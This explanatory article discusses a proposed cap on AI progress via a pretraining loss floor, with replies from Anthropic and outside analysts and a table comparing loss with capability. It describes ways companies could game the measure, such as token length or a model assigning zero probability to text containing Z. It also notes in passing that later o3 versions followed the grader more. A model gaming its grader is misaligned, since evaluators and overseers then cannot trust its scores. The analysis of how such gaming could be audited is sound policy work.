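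The proposal names AI developers as the actors and suggests a measure, but it lacks the other parts of a cap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did explain that a shared rule matters because a cautious company falls behind without one. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and that this hurt its competitive position.

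Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected to relying on loss alone. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The table gives figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of capability.

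| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability index, so a required minimum loss of 0.89 would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Similarly, a treaty that counts launchers encourages countries to fit more warheads to each missile. The o3 experiment supports the warning, since its later versions had more reinforcement learning and followed the grader more.

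Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. Among models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same holds for them, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to put more effort into the later stages.

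Kaplan's other objection, according to oaoage, is that companies could game the measure through the way they set up training or the format of the evaluation. A company could do this just by using longer tokens. Suppose the floor is an average loss of 0.75 per token, and a model's losses on a passage of code add up to 70. If the passage contains 100 tokens, the average is 0.70 and the model breaks the limit. If longer tokens reduce the count to 90, the average is about 0.78 and the model complies, although it predicts the passage equally well.

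Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic already uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. Scoring each character instead of each token would remove this difference. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test.

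Deliberate gaming would be harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so it stays above any floor. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about whether an unusual training method counts as gaming.

Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep inventing better training methods that the cap prevents them from fully using. Progress could jump if the cap ended or one company broke it. Japan had similar unused capacity in its submarine tenders, which it converted into aircraft carriers after leaving the naval treaties. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect auditors to catch the worst gaming and developers to improve the standard over time.
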